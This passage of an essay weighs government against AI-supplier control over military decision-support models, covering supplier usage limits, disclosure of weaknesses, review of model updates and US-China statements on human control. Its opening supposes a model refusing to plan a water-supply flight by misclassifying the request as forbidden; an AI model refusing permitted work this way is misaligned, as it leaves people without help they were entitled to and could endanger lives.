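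The government has a strong case against a supplier's off switch. Suppose a model refuses to plan the flight carrying water to the company on the hill because it misclassifies the request as forbidden. Soldiers could die because of a rule that voters never approved and commanders can't overrule. An elected government also answers to the public for how it fights, while a supplier answers mainly to its owners.

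The supplier has the strongest case for a condition that reflects what it knows about the model. If tests show that the model often treats old records as current, a ban on using it to select targets is like a helicopter's weight limit. A ban on mass surveillance instead reflects a judgement about what a government should do, which better tests wouldn't settle, though a company can still decline to sell for that purpose. If the department rejects a limit based on test results, it should bear most of the responsibility for what follows.

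The supplier may also know too little to enforce its conditions, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude's role in the Minab strike suggests. A sensible arrangement would let suppliers refuse sales and set limits in their contracts. It would also require them to disclose known weaknesses, but give them no power to stop a system during an operation. The department would then have to make sure the commander knew about those weaknesses, rather than leaving them deep in a long document.

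Replacing one supplier's model with another's can also change the advice commanders receive, as the differences between models in Drinkall's simulations suggest. The Cove's article cites the Anthropic dispute as a reason for a new legal review whenever a decision-support model is updated, retrained or replaced. A full review of every small update would be too slow, but a fixed set of legal tests could run automatically each time, and lawyers could examine any change in the results.

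Governments have also begun to discuss human control with one another. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

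Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. That commitment covers one decision, so it is fairly clear what would break it. The commitment Bessent described is far broader, but "involved" could mean almost anything. The word would cover the captain's part in the decision to shell the warehouse, even though the captain gave each target four minutes.
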